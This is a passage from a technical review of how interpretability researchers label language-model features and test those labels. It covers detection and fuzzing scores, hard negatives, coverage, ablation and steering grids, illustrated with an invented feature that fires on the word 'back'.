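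The result supports the weakest of the three claims behind a label, that the fragments are alike. It is little evidence of what makes them alike, because 20 excerpts that all have "in" marked are easy to tell from 20 excerpts with unrelated words marked. Grouping tokens by spelling alone, without running a language model, should also score almost perfectly. The test doesn't involve any labels either, so Gemini could pick the right set every time and still label it incorrectly.

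The comparison with SAE features is also uneven. With 64 clusters, each has about 161,000 candidate excerpts, so the best 20 are the top 0.01%. An SAE feature averages about 39, so its best 20 include roughly half of the places where it fires, and many of those activations are weak. The researcher points out this difference. A fairer test would take the 20 excerpts from the same percentile range for both.

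The same experiment also used activation patching, in which the researcher replaced the vector at the last token of a prompt with one pointing towards the centre of a chosen cluster, then let the model continue. After "import java", the model normally continued with a Java library whose name begins with "java". When the researcher patched in the centre of a cluster for "org" in such names, it continued with a library whose name begins with "org". In the other example, the researcher cut a sentence off after "was" and patched in the centre of a cluster for full stops, and the model started a new sentence.

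These are only two examples, but they show that a cluster's centre can replace a real activation, even though an average of many vectors could have been unusable by the later layers. However, the patch overwrites everything the model had represented at that token. Copying the vector from any single occurrence of "org" would probably have the same effect, so the experiment doesn't show that the model uses the cluster as a unit.

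### Testing activation clusters on known concepts

*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) compares activation clusters with SAE features on a more demanding test. Its algorithm goes through the activations once. Each activation joins the nearest existing exemplar if it lies within a set distance, and otherwise becomes a new exemplar, so the distance determines the number of clusters.

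Rumbelow tested clusters on 500 concepts, such as "biographical information about a person". For each concept, Rumbelow used 144 labelled texts to find the cluster that best separated matching texts from the rest, then scored that cluster on 72 new texts so that luck in the search wouldn't inflate the result. In a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the average AUC was 0.937 for clusters and 0.911 for SAE features chosen the same way.

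However, a classifier that only counts words reached 0.931. Most of these concepts are apparently easy to recognise from vocabulary, so a high score doesn't show that a cluster captures meaning beyond particular words. The concepts also come from automatic descriptions of SAE features.

The clusters depend on the order in which the activations arrive. Rumbelow built them with five orders and matched them across runs. Clusters with many members that point in similar directions were the most reproducible. When clusters were ranked by a combination of size and how closely their members' directions agreed, the top fifth had an average cosine similarity of 0.80 to 0.83 with their counterparts in other runs, compared with 0.59 to 0.62 for the bottom fifth. A researcher can calculate this ranking from a single run and use it to set aside the least stable clusters before naming any.

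### Document vectors made from SAE features

In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) turn whole texts into vectors of SAE features. They run Llama 3.3 70B on a text and record the highest activation of each of 65,536 SAE units across its tokens. For clustering, they reduce each entry to whether the unit fired, and compare two texts by the share of active units the texts have in common. Since the units have labels, a researcher can also keep only those related to a chosen aspect, such as tone.

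They compared how well these vectors and sentence embeddings grouped 1,000 written solutions to school mathematics problems by style of reasoning. For the SAE vectors, they kept the 500 units whose labels were closest to "step by step reasoning", and they gave an instruction-following encoder a similar request. To check the clusters, they had a language model assign each solution to a cluster using only the cluster descriptions. The accuracy below is the share of a cluster's solutions that the model put back in that cluster. Guessing would give 33%.

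| Vectors | What the three clusters have in common | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sentence embeddings | Time and speed; money; counting objects | 42%; 94%; 98% |
| Instruction-following encoder | Time; money; counting objects | 52%; 98%; 88% |
| Filtered SAE features | "First" and "then"; "so" and "since"; direct solutions | 75%; 55%; 73% |

Both encoders grouped the solutions by subject, but only the SAE vectors grouped them by how people had written them. Jiang and colleagues also measured how distinct each cluster was in the ordinary embedding space, compared with random groups of the same size. The ordinary clusters were 16 to 46 standard deviations more distinct than random groups, but the SAE clusters were only 2 to 4, so someone clustering with the ordinary encoder would probably have missed the SAE clusters.

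The experiment shows that the two kinds of vector group text differently, but not that SAE vectors are better in general. The descriptions of the SAE clusters were less accurate, averaging 68% compared with 78% for the ordinary clusters. The instruction-following encoder dates from 2023, and newer ones follow such requests better. Nothing in an SAE's training makes similar texts activate similar sets of units, and the comparison weights every unit equally. In earlier tests by the same team, neither kind of vector recovered the known sentiment and emotion labels of tweets.

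Jiang and colleagues use Llama to analyse texts that may come from any source, so their clusters don't explain Llama. But the vectors could help to explain a feature if they came from the explained model. For the invented feature, the researcher could list the units that are active in all six fragments and rarely active in other text. A unit for the word "back" should be on that list. The researcher couldn't read the entries of an ordinary embedding in this way. However, the list's usefulness depends on the units' labels, which come from the same kind of automatic naming and can have the same errors.

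### What an outside encoder still offers

Outside encoders remain more practical for much of this work. They need only text, so they can be used on a classifier whose owner doesn't release its weights. A researcher can use the same encoder for every model, and so compare the labels of a BERT neuron and a Llama feature in the same space. Comparing the two models' own vectors takes extra steps because they have different lengths and unrelated axes. With an encoder, the researcher also doesn't have to choose which layer of the explained model to cluster.

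Encoders also tend to produce groups that people recognise, because they are trained on texts that people or language models have paired as similar. Clusters from a model's own activations are less reliably recognisable. Annotators couldn't interpret about one in eight of the BERT clusters, and a large share of the clusters in the seven models Sajjad and colleagues studied matched no category. Many of these unmatched clusters combine categories, such as countries with their adjectives, and a person can still describe them. But a cluster that nobody can describe can't provide a label, even if it reflects something real in the model.

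A researcher with access to the weights can use both kinds of similarity. Neuron embeddings require little extra computation, since the model has already computed the incoming vector by the time the neuron fires. Fragments on which the two methods disagree are the most informative. If the encoder places "money back" far from "lower back" but their neuron embeddings are nearly the same, the feature may be responding to something they share, such as the word "back", and the test texts should include "she came back late".

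## Testing whether a label predicts when the feature fires

If a feature responds to refunds, it should fire on refund texts that the labeller never received. To test a label, researchers use it to sort unseen texts into those that should activate the feature and those that shouldn't, then run the explained model on them to see which ones do. The result depends heavily on which texts they choose.

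### Two labels and forty texts

Take 40 new texts, 20 of them about refunds. Half of the refund texts contain the word "back", and so do half of the others. The invented feature fires on exactly the 20 texts with "back":

| | Contains "back" | Doesn't contain "back" |
|---|---|---|
| About refunds | 10 texts, all fire | 10 texts, all silent |
| About something else | 10 texts, all fire | 10 texts, all silent |

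A label's precision is the share of matching texts that activate the feature. Its recall is the share of activating texts that match the label. Twenty texts match the label "refunds", 20 activate the feature, and ten do both, so the label's precision and recall are both 0.5, no better than guessing by coin toss. The label "the word 'back'" scores 1.0 on both measures.

Now suppose the researcher tests the labels on the 20 activating texts from the refund cluster, with 20 random texts as controls. Every text from the cluster is about refunds, and probably none of the random ones is. "Refunds" and "the word 'back'" now both have perfect precision and recall. The test can't distinguish the right label from one that does no better than chance, because it includes neither refund texts without "back" nor "back" texts unrelated to refunds.

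### Detection, fuzzing and embedding scores

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, introduced several tests of this kind for SAE features that take little compute. Until then, most researchers used simulation, in which a language model predicts the activation at every token from the label. Three of the new tests only require distinguishing text that activates the feature from text that doesn't.

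In detection, a language model acts as the judge. It receives the label and five texts at a time, and answers 1 or 0 for each text, depending on whether the text fits the label. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) defines the score as

$$DS=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\mathbf{1}\{\hat y(c)=y(c)\}$$

Here $C$ is the set of test texts, $y(c)$ is 1 if the feature fires anywhere in text $c$ and 0 otherwise, and $\hat y(c)$ is the judge's answer. The score is the share of correct answers. If the feature fires in only 10 of 100 texts, a judge that always answers 0 scores 0.9. The test should therefore use equal numbers of texts with and without firing, or compute accuracy separately for each group and average the two.

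In fuzzing, each text has some tokens marked, and the judge decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. The feature fires on the marked tokens in positive items but not in negative items.

The embedding score uses a sentence encoder instead of a judge. The encoder embeds the texts and the label, treating the label as a search query. The researcher then ranks the texts by cosine similarity to the label. The score is the AUC of this ranking.

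Paulo and colleagues compared the tests with human ratings of 81 labels, and estimated what each test would cost:

| Test | What it predicts | Rank correlation with human ratings | Cost per 100,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Which texts activate the feature | 0.59 | $588 |
| Fuzzing | Which marked tokens activate it | 0.69 | $676 |
| Simulation | The activation at every token | 0.60 | $3,600 |
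| Embedding | Which texts activate it, by similarity | 0.32 | $50 |

The human raters judged how well a label described the text they were shown, so a test's agreement with their ratings doesn't prove that it finds true labels.

Fuzzing and detection can give the same label very different scores. One feature of Gemma 2 9B fires on "is" in certain explanatory sentences, and its label begins "Verbs that link a subject to additional information". The label scored 0.90 in fuzzing but only 0.43 in detection, because it describes the right kind of token but is little help in predicting which sentences the feature fires in.

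With labels from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the median score was 0.76 for fuzzing, 0.74 for detection and 0.68 for embedding. Randomly assigned labels scored 0.51 on all three. Paulo and colleagues also found that SAE features scored well above neurons, the opposite of what Kopf and colleagues concluded from PRISM's scores.

These tests used 100 activating texts per feature, ten from each tenth of the activation range, and 100 random texts that did not activate it. For one feature, drawing the labeller's examples from the whole range improved the label. When the labeller received only the strongest examples, it wrote a label about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect, which scored 0.80 in fuzzing and 0.74 in detection. When the examples came from the whole range, the label also mentioned "buff" and the television character Buffy, and the scores rose to 0.95 and 0.93.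 The feature probably responds to the spelling "buff", much as the invented feature responds to "back".

For another feature, the full range of examples produced a worse label, a vague one about prepositions and articles that scored 0.57 and 0.54 on the two tests. The strongest examples produced a label about food that scored 0.89 on both. So it makes sense to write candidate labels from both samples but test all of them on the full range.

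A test with equal numbers of active and silent texts is a poor measure of how often a label would be right in ordinary text. Most of the features that Paulo and colleagues studied are active in less than 0.1% of the data. Suppose a label matches 90% of the texts that activate such a feature and 1% of the silent ones. In the balanced test, its precision is 99%. Among 100,000 ordinary texts, of which 0.1% are active, it matches 90 of the 100 active ones and 999 silent ones, so its precision is about 8%.

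### Writing new text to fit the label

A corpus may contain few texts that match a label, so some researchers have a language model write them. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Black Box Text Modules in Natural Language with Language Models*, built this into a method called SASC, short for Summarize and Score. It works for any function $f$ that turns a text into a number:

1. Run every three-word sequence from a corpus through $f$ and keep the 50 with the highest output.
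2. Give a language model 30 of these at random and have it propose five labels.
3. For each label, have the model write ten sentences that fit it and ten unrelated ones.
4. Run all the sentences through $f$, calculate the score below and keep the label with the highest score.

$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{mean of }f(\text{matching text})-\text{mean of }f(\text{unrelated text})}{\sigma_f}$$

The denominator $\sigma_f$ is the standard deviation of $f$ over the corpus, so a score of 1 means matching text raises the output by one standard deviation.

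To check SASC against known answers, Singh and colleagues built 54 artificial functions, each with its own key phrase, such as "related to math". SASC recovered the phrase in 88% of cases when the corpus suited the function, and in 67% when the corpus came from an unrelated dataset. Without the step that tests and scores candidate explanations, the 88% fell to 75%.

But each of these functions measures how close an encoder places a text to the key phrase. The experiment therefore shows that SASC can recover a meaning when the function is designed to respond to meaning. None of the functions fires on a single word regardless of topic.

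Singh and colleagues also applied SASC to 31 features of BERT that people had already labelled. SASC's label scored higher for 61% of them, and its labels averaged 1.6, compared with 1.0 for the human labels. Some of this advantage is luck, because SASC kept the highest-scoring of five candidate labels for each feature, while people had supplied only one per feature. If a feature's output varies as much between generated sentences as it does over the corpus, choosing the highest of five equally good labels adds about 0.5 to the score.

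SASC produced the label "leaving or being left" for a feature that people had described as responding to the word "left" as a verb, and "names of parks" for one they had described as responding to the word "park". Sentences about leaving often contain "left", and names of parks nearly always contain "park", so SASC's labels could score well even if the features respond only to the words.

The same problem affects the label "refunds". Suppose a language model writes ten texts about refunds and six of them contain "back", as complaints about money often do, while 5% of the control texts contain it. If the feature is equally active on every "back", and ties count as half, the AUC is 0.78. If the researcher tells the model to avoid the word, the AUC drops to 0.48. A researcher who suspects that the feature responds to a shared word should run the test with and without this instruction.

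CoSy, a 2024 method for image models, also generates inputs from a label and compares the activations on them with those on control data. PRISM's AUC test does the same with text.

### Choosing hard negatives

Random texts on which the feature doesn't fire are easy negatives, because most of them are nothing like the activating texts. Paulo and colleagues point out that these texts rarely contain the token on which the feature fires, and that the test therefore can't show whether the feature responds to that token everywhere or only in some contexts.

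A hard negative is a text that resembles the activating ones but on which the feature does not fire. The best way to find useful hard negatives is to write down a rival label and collect texts on which the two labels disagree. For example, "They refunded my ticket" matches the label "refunds" but not the rival label "the word 'back'". The feature does not fire on this text, so it is a hard negative for "refunds". The feature does fire on "She came back late", which "refunds" misses. A good test needs both kinds of text, and the table of forty texts includes the same number for each combination of the two labels.

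This rule requires a rival label, which can come from words that all the clusters share or from another cluster's label. Two recent papers find hard negatives automatically, using other features of the same SAE.

*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) proposes discrimination scoring. For each feature, the method finds neighbours, which are other features that fire on many of the same texts. It then checks whether a judge, given the feature's label, prefers a text that activates the feature over one that activates a neighbour instead. If a neighbour responds to refunds, its texts will include "They refunded my ticket", and "refunds" will fail as a label for the "back" feature. Labels that fit many features prompted the paper. In one published collection, 101 features share the label "plural nouns". Such a label can pass a detection test for each feature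 without helping anyone tell them apart.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests each label separately against random silent texts and against silent texts on which a similar feature fires. Two features are similar if they write into the model in nearly the same direction. Two language models each judge the labels the other wrote, so a model cannot score well merely because it can interpret its own wording.

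Both methods depend on which other features the SAE contains. If no other feature responds to refunds, the methods may never supply a refund text without "back", and a handwritten rival is then the only safeguard.

A hard negative doesn't always mean the label is wrong. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes feature absorption, in which a general feature such as "math" doesn't fire because a more specific one, such as "algebra", fires instead. Texts about algebra then lower the precision of the label "math". The researcher can correct the label to "math, except algebra" instead of discarding it.

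### Several labels for one feature

A polysemantic feature's labels should together cover nearly all the texts that activate it, but no single label has to cover them all. Recall should therefore be measured for the labels as a set.

Let $A$ be the set of texts that activate the feature, and $L_k$ the set of texts that match label $k$. Then

$$\text{precision}_k=\frac{|A\cap L_k|}{|L_k|},\qquad \text{coverage}=\frac{|A\cap(L_1\cup\dots\cup L_K)|}{|A|}$$

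Precision and coverage need separate samples. To measure precision, the researcher collects new texts that match one label and counts how many activate the feature. To measure coverage, the researcher randomly samples from all the places where the feature fires and counts how many match at least one label.

Suppose the "back" feature, which fires on that word, has the labels "refunds", "the body" and "past dates". Of 100 random texts on which it fires, 25 concern refunds, 20 the body and 15 past dates. The other 40, such as "she came back late", fit none of the labels, so the coverage is 60%. Of 100 new refund texts, the feature fires on the 30 that contain "back", so the precision of "refunds" is 0.30. The coverage would have been close to 100% if the researcher had sampled from the three clusters, since each label describes one of them.

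The coverage sample should also include texts that HDBSCAN marked as noise, because leaving them out would hide the firings that the clusters don't account for.

Coverage can only rise as a researcher adds labels, and the label "any English text" would cover everything, so coverage needs two baselines. The first is the share of silent texts that match at least one label. If the labels cover 60% of the active texts and 55% of the silent ones, they explain very little about when the feature fires. The second is the coverage of the same number of labels taken from other features, a comparison that Kopf and colleagues made for PRISM's AUC.

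Removing one label at a time also shows how much the coverage depends on each. Of NeuronScope's three explanations of the "Rolla" neuron, the broadest covers nearly everything the other two do, so removing either of those would hardly change the coverage. Comparing the precision of all three would then show how broad the label should be.

### When one encoder forms and scores the clusters

Checking clusters with the same encoder that formed them largely guarantees a good result. The embedding score and the average similarity within each cluster are convenient because they take little compute and can use an encoder that is already at hand, but both have this problem if that encoder formed the clusters.

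For embeddings of length 1, the arithmetic is exact. In a cluster of $n$ fragments whose average pairwise cosine similarity is $\bar c$, the within-cluster sum of squares is

$$\mathrm{SSE}=(n-1)(1-\bar c)$$

K-means minimises the total of this quantity over all clusters, so a high $\bar c$ only confirms that the algorithm worked. Clustering random fragments from the corpus would also raise $\bar c$.

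The embedding score has the same weakness if the activating texts come from one cluster. A label such as "refunds" summarises texts that the encoder grouped together, so the label's embedding is likely to be near those texts and far from random ones. Paulo and colleagues avoided this by choosing the texts by activation alone.

The embedding test can penalise a correct label. One feature fires on "plus", and its label is about logical operators and conjunctions. The label scored 0.73 in simulation but 0.43 in the embedding test, which is below chance. The encoder compares the label with the topic of a whole sentence, and sentences containing "plus" can be about anything. A label such as "the word 'back'" would probably score just as badly.

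*Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues, 2025) uses an encoder to evaluate features of classifiers. Its method, ClassifSAE, trains an SAE on a classifier's internal vectors, together with a small second classifier that must reproduce the original decisions from a few of the SAE's units. Another training term discourages units from firing on more than about 10% of the sentences.

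A unit's activations are first divided into a low and a high group, and only the high group counts as active, which excludes tiny activations that may be noise. A version of Sentence-BERT then embeds the active sentences. The first score, ConceptSim, is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of these sentences. The second, SentenceSim, measures whether sentences that share more of their strongest units are also more alike.

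ClassifSAE had the highest ConceptSim score on six of the seven language models tested. On the seventh, a Llama model, the older method ConceptSHAP scored slightly higher (0.39 against 0.37). Averaged over four datasets, ClassifSAE's units scored 0.35 to 0.47 standard deviations above the typical similarity of two sentences, compared with 0.06 to 0.31 for an ordinary SAE. A unit that fired on a random tenth of the sentences would score about zero, so the advantage doesn't come from rarity alone. The result also isn't circular, because the classifier's vectors determine the units and the encoder is used only at the end.

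Le Bail and colleagues present ConceptSim as a measure of precision, but its calculation doesn't use the label. With the invented vectors from the clustering example, the six "back" fragments have a ConceptSim of −0.07, while the two refund fragments alone have 0.99. ConceptSim can therefore give a low score to a feature that follows one simple rule and a high score to one that fires on an arbitrary part of a single topic.

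Their precision and recall are also swapped relative to those used for labels. They treat the feature as a detector of a concept, so their precision is the share of activating texts that contain the concept, which is the label's recall. They don't measure how often texts with the concept activate the feature, because that would require knowing which texts contain the concept. For the "back" feature, that measurement would count the refund texts that don't activate it.

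*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) uses an encoder's similarity scores as training targets. ChatGPT writes concepts for each class, such as "Overpriced" for negative restaurant reviews, and the encoder scores every text by its similarity to every concept. Sun and colleagues then train one neuron per concept to reproduce these scores, and a final layer predicts the class from the neurons.

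They don't trust the raw similarities, so they add a correction step. If $y$ is the text's class, $M(c)$ is the class for which ChatGPT wrote concept $c$, and $S_c$ is the similarity, the corrected score is

$$S'_c=\begin{cases}S_c & \text{if } S_c>0 \text{ and } M(c)=y\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With the correction, accuracy rose by 1.0 to 4.9 points on four datasets and came close to an ordinary fine-tuned model's. This doesn't show that the corrected scores describe the texts better, because the correction puts the class itself into the training targets, which would help the final layer even if the concept names were wrong. The correction can also delete a correct score. For example, a positive review that calls a restaurant delicious but overpriced gets zero for "Overpriced".

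Sun and colleagues tested the finished neurons with human raters and a separate language model. Testing them with the same encoder would mostly have shown that the training had worked. The raters scored how well the neurons' concepts matched their most activating texts at 4.12 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.75 for an earlier approach. When the researchers switched off the "Overpriced" neuron, 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive, and the language model classified 79% of these as implying overpricing. This is useful evidence from outside the encoder, but it's hard to know how strong it is without the percentage for other negative reviews.

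The explained model's activations on new text are a better standard for judging a label than any encoder's similarity scores, because neither the encoder nor the labeller affects them.

### Scores that don't depend on the label

Even when a test takes the feature's activations as the correct answers, how a researcher prepares the test items can reveal those answers. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored fuzzing tests for 500 random SAE features of GPT-2 small on Neuronpedia. The activating items are 17-token excerpts cut around the strongest activation, so the marked token is usually in the middle. Chen tried a rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked, without using the label or the text. Its accuracy, averaged over active and silent items, was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had used the labels.

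Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the program's code. If the marks in the silent items were in random positions, the rule would score 0.880, and its lead would no longer be clear. But a rule based only on the number of marks, which doesn't depend on those positions, scored 0.969.

A high score on such items can't by itself be credited to the label. That doesn't mean the language models used the middle-token rule. They rarely followed it on the few items where it gives the wrong answer (16 for each judge). If active and silent items had the same pattern of marks, any rule based on the marks alone would score exactly 0.5.

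Chen recommends reporting the best score a rule can reach without the label, along with the score for shuffled labels. On excerpts cut at random places, one judge's simulated activations correlated with the real ones at 0.331 when it used the right labels and at 0.013 when it used labels from other features. That gap is much stronger evidence that the labels predict when features fire than a high score alone would be.

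*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that the testing pipeline's settings, such as the corpus and the examples sampled, change scores more than the design of the SAE does. Detection scores from two papers are therefore hard to compare unless both used the same texts and controls.

A small experiment from 2026 shows that a poor score can be hard to interpret. A researcher had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label 40 random SAE features of Gemma 3 27B in three ways. For the first, Claude read the five texts that activated the feature most. For the other two, it read descriptions of Gemma's internal vectors at those texts, written by a system trained to describe such vectors. A newer Claude model then judged the labels on the texts ranked sixth to fifteenth by activation, mixed with texts that activate other features.

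All three sets of labels scored close to chance in detection and fuzzing. In the embedding test, texts that activated the feature were only 0.01 to 0.02 closer to the label than texts that didn't, and for about 40% of the labels they were further away. For one feature, the first label named tokens from "Redbubble", an online marketplace, and the second described guides to selling products online. The top three texts fit both labels, but the seventh was a note about a software fix and the eighth was an article about an Indian bandit.

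The researcher suggests that five top examples don't represent the feature's weaker activations, and also considers that the tests may be faulty. The first explanation seems incomplete, since texts ranked sixth to fifteenth are still among the strongest known. The features may have had no simple description, or something may have gone wrong in the scoring. Testing a few features with a known rule, such as one that fires on a single word, would have helped to distinguish these possibilities. If the correct label for such a feature also scored near chance, the test would be at fault.

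### Good labels for random networks

A label can also pass a sound test without describing anything the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia language models with random numbers, trained SAEs on the resulting activations, and had a Llama model label and test 100 features from each SAE. In many settings, especially with larger models, the fuzzing scores were about as high as for the trained models. For the smallest models, the trained versions scored clearly higher.

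These labels can be accurate even when the network is random. The word "back" has the same starting vector every time it occurs, and some of that consistency remains after the random layers. An SAE can therefore learn a unit that fires on "back", and the label "the word 'back'" will predict its firing well. When Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector at every occurrence, the scores fell to near chance.

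Paulo and colleagues report a median fuzzing score of only 0.55 in a check that sounds similar, but they randomised the SAE and left the language model intact. An untrained SAE hasn't learned the consistent directions, so its units are harder to describe.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference in what the features respond to. They measured how a feature's activation is spread over different tokens, using the entropy

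$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $t$. A feature that fires only on "back" has an entropy of 0, and one that divides its activation equally among four words has an entropy of 2. In trained models the entropy rose in later layers, while in random ones it stayed low.

A researcher can calculate this entropy from the fragments before writing any label. An entropy near zero strongly suggests that "refunds", "the body" and "past dates" all describe the contexts in which a single word appears. It isn't proof, because a feature that fires on the full stop after a sentence about refunds also has an entropy of zero, and "refunds" is largely right for that feature. A researcher can test that label using full stops after sentences about other topics as hard negatives.

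## Testing whether the model uses the labelled concept

A label can predict exactly when a feature fires without describing how the feature affects the model. Huang and colleagues intervened on GPT-2 XL neurons that GPT-4 had explained, and found little or no causal effect to support even the most confident explanations. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) cites a finding by Paulo and colleagues that a label's score for predicting activation has a weak negative correlation with the feature's causal role.

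### Why firing and effect come apart

A feature can predict a model's decision without affecting it, because properties of text occur together. Zhao, Joty and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts*, compare this to hot weather, which raises both ice cream sales and sunburns, although ice cream doesn't cause sunburn. Suppose a classifier of film reviews has a feature that fires on a popular director's name. Reviews with that name are mostly positive, so the feature predicts the decision well. But if the decision depends only on the praise in the review, switching the feature off won't change it.

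A feature can also respond to one thing and promote another, like the business feature that promotes the concept of war. Arad and colleagues measured how common this is among 100 random SAE features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models. For each feature, they listed the 20 output tokens that its direction in the model most promotes. The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that are on this list. The output score measures how much raising the feature's activation increases the probability of a token on the list. In the first half of the layers, features typically had high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern was reversed. Few features in any layer scored high on both.

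An output score near zero means that the text a feature fires on is a poor guide to the text it produces. The feature may still have an effect, since the score covers only those 20 tokens after one short prompt.

Redundancy causes the opposite error, making a feature look useless even though the model uses what it represents. *Many Are My Names* (2026) points out that an SAE may spread one representation over several features. Removing one feature leaves the information in the others, so the test understates how much the model uses that representation.

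### Deleting or replacing the fragments

The simplest intervention is to delete the clustered fragment from the input and measure how much the model's output changes. This works like the masking scores for caption phrases and needs no access to the model's internals. A large change supports the claim that the model uses the fragment, provided that deleting random fragments of the same length from the same texts changes the output less.

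But deleting words can also break the sentence's grammar. "I asked for my money back" becomes "I asked for my", and the model may be reacting to the broken grammar. Replacing the words avoids this problem and can help distinguish between competing labels. If the model uses the concept of refunds, changing the sentence to "I asked for a refund" should have little effect on the output. If it uses the word "back" instead, that change should alter the output, and "I asked her to come back" should preserve more of the original effect.

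Changing words in the input is a nearly sufficient test for a classifier, because the label is meant to explain the classifier's decision. It is weaker evidence for a feature's label. Changing "back" to "refund" alters everything in the model that responds to either word, so attributing the effect to one feature requires intervening on that feature.

### Removing the feature

To remove a feature, the researcher sets its activation to zero while the model runs. (Setting it to its average is a gentler alternative.) Let $y(x)$ be some measure of the output on text $x$, such as the probability of a particular next word, and $y_{-f}(x)$ the same measure without feature $f$. Over a set of texts $X$, the effect is

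$$E_f=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\bigl(y(x)-y_{-f}(x)\bigr)$$

The number to report is $E_f$ minus the average effect of removing random features of equal size. The random features have to be active on the same texts at about the same strength. Removing an inactive feature does nothing, so a comparison with inactive features would make any active feature look important.

Here are invented results for the "back" feature:

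| Text so far | Next word | Probability before | Without the feature | Without a random active feature | Effect beyond random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "money back" | "guarantee" | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| "lower back" | "pain" | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| "full refund" | "policy" | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.17 | −0.03 |

The first row alone would seem to support the label "refunds", but the other two show that the effect follows the word.

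A null result is harder to interpret. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) reports removing 300 SAE features one at a time, chosen because they fired often and correlated with whether the model's answers were correct. Removing each one had a negligible effect on accuracy and on the reliability of the model's confidence. This could be because other features carry the same information, but steering with the top 50 to 300 features together didn't help either, so it's more likely that the features correlate with correctness without affecting it.

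Zhao and colleagues raised the same worry about discovered text concepts in 2023. They took the vectors from a classifier's second-to-last layer, described them with ten concepts, and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed when they removed one concept. Their method, HI-Concept, adds a training term that rewards concepts whose removal changes the output. The table gives results for BERT on film reviews and news articles. "Match lost" is the drop, in percentage points, in how often a reconstruction from the concepts reproduces BERT's decision.

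| Method | Film reviews: change in output | Film reviews: match lost | News: change in output | News: match lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 0.038 | 1.6 | 0.028 | 7.2 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.050 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 4.4 |
| HI-Concept | 0.104 | 9.5 | 0.058 | 10.5 |

On the film reviews, the ten k-means clusters together reproduced 98.7% of BERT's decisions, yet removing one of them had little effect. A set of clusters can therefore contain nearly all the information behind a decision even if no single cluster has much effect. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to correlation, but the other nine clusters may also have compensated for the missing one. Removing several at once would have helped test this.

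HI-Concept's lead is not very surprising, because the method trains on the quantity that the table reports. Without that training term, removing concepts changed the output on the news articles by 0.029, about the same as for k-means. The removal also acts on a reconstruction of BERT's vector, so it is unclear how much BERT's own output would change.

### Raising the feature

Removing a feature tests whether the model needs it in a given setting, while raising its activation (steering) tests whether it is enough to produce the effect. If the label "refunds" describes what the feature does, steering should make the model bring up refunds in coherent text more often than raising other features by the same amount does.

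Strongly amplifying a feature can produce words that match its label even when the model isn't using the labelled concept. Arad and colleagues amplified an early-layer feature that activates on "primary". At moderate strength it had no clear effect, and at high strength the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". Someone counting school-related words would have recorded a success for the label "education". Amplification worked better on a late-layer feature with a high output score. At the right strength, the model mentioned hair in a readable sentence about a girl in a crowd.

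Selecting features by output score generally improved steering. On AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods, strict selection raised Arad and colleagues' score from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another. (The "2–3x" improvement in their abstract is measured from AxBench's own, lower scores.) Prompting the model to mention the concept scored about 1.07 in both layers. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also finds that correlation between activations and behaviour is a suboptimal basis for choosing which features to steer.

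If pushing on a feature has no effect, the push may have been too weak. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), 2.7% of features in one layer of a 9-billion-parameter model and 46% in a later layer didn't respond within the tested range, though all the features had first passed a check that changing them shifts the output at all. When there is an effect, the push may have moved the model's vectors outside the range that ordinary text produces. *Many Are My Names* therefore relies on the direction and consistency of an effect and ignores its size.

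### Steering grids

Most researchers who check a label by steering use one feature at one strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) argue in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* that this can hide what the feature causes. They add $c\,\hat w$ to the model's vector at every token, where $\hat w$ is the feature's direction scaled to length 1 and $c$ is the strength. They vary $c$ from strongly negative to strongly positive, and compare a single feature with a set of features and with random directions.

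They ran it on three small chat models, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. One Qwen feature got the label "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active in answers that open with statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They asked Qwen eight questions about itself, including "Are you sentient?", with twelve answers to each question at every strength:

| Strength $c$ | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
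|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

For scale, the vectors have an average length of about 1,577 on the prompts. The left half of the table fits the label, since pushing against the feature removes disclaimers. The right half doesn't, because at +500 Qwen also dropped most of its disclaimers and began to describe itself as deep in contemplation. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label describes when the feature is active, but not what the direction causes over its whole range.

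The Qwen evidence is shaky, though. Only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 were free of repeated phrases and had a normal variety of words, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. The usual check for words repeated in a row and very short answers had flagged none of the answers at +500.

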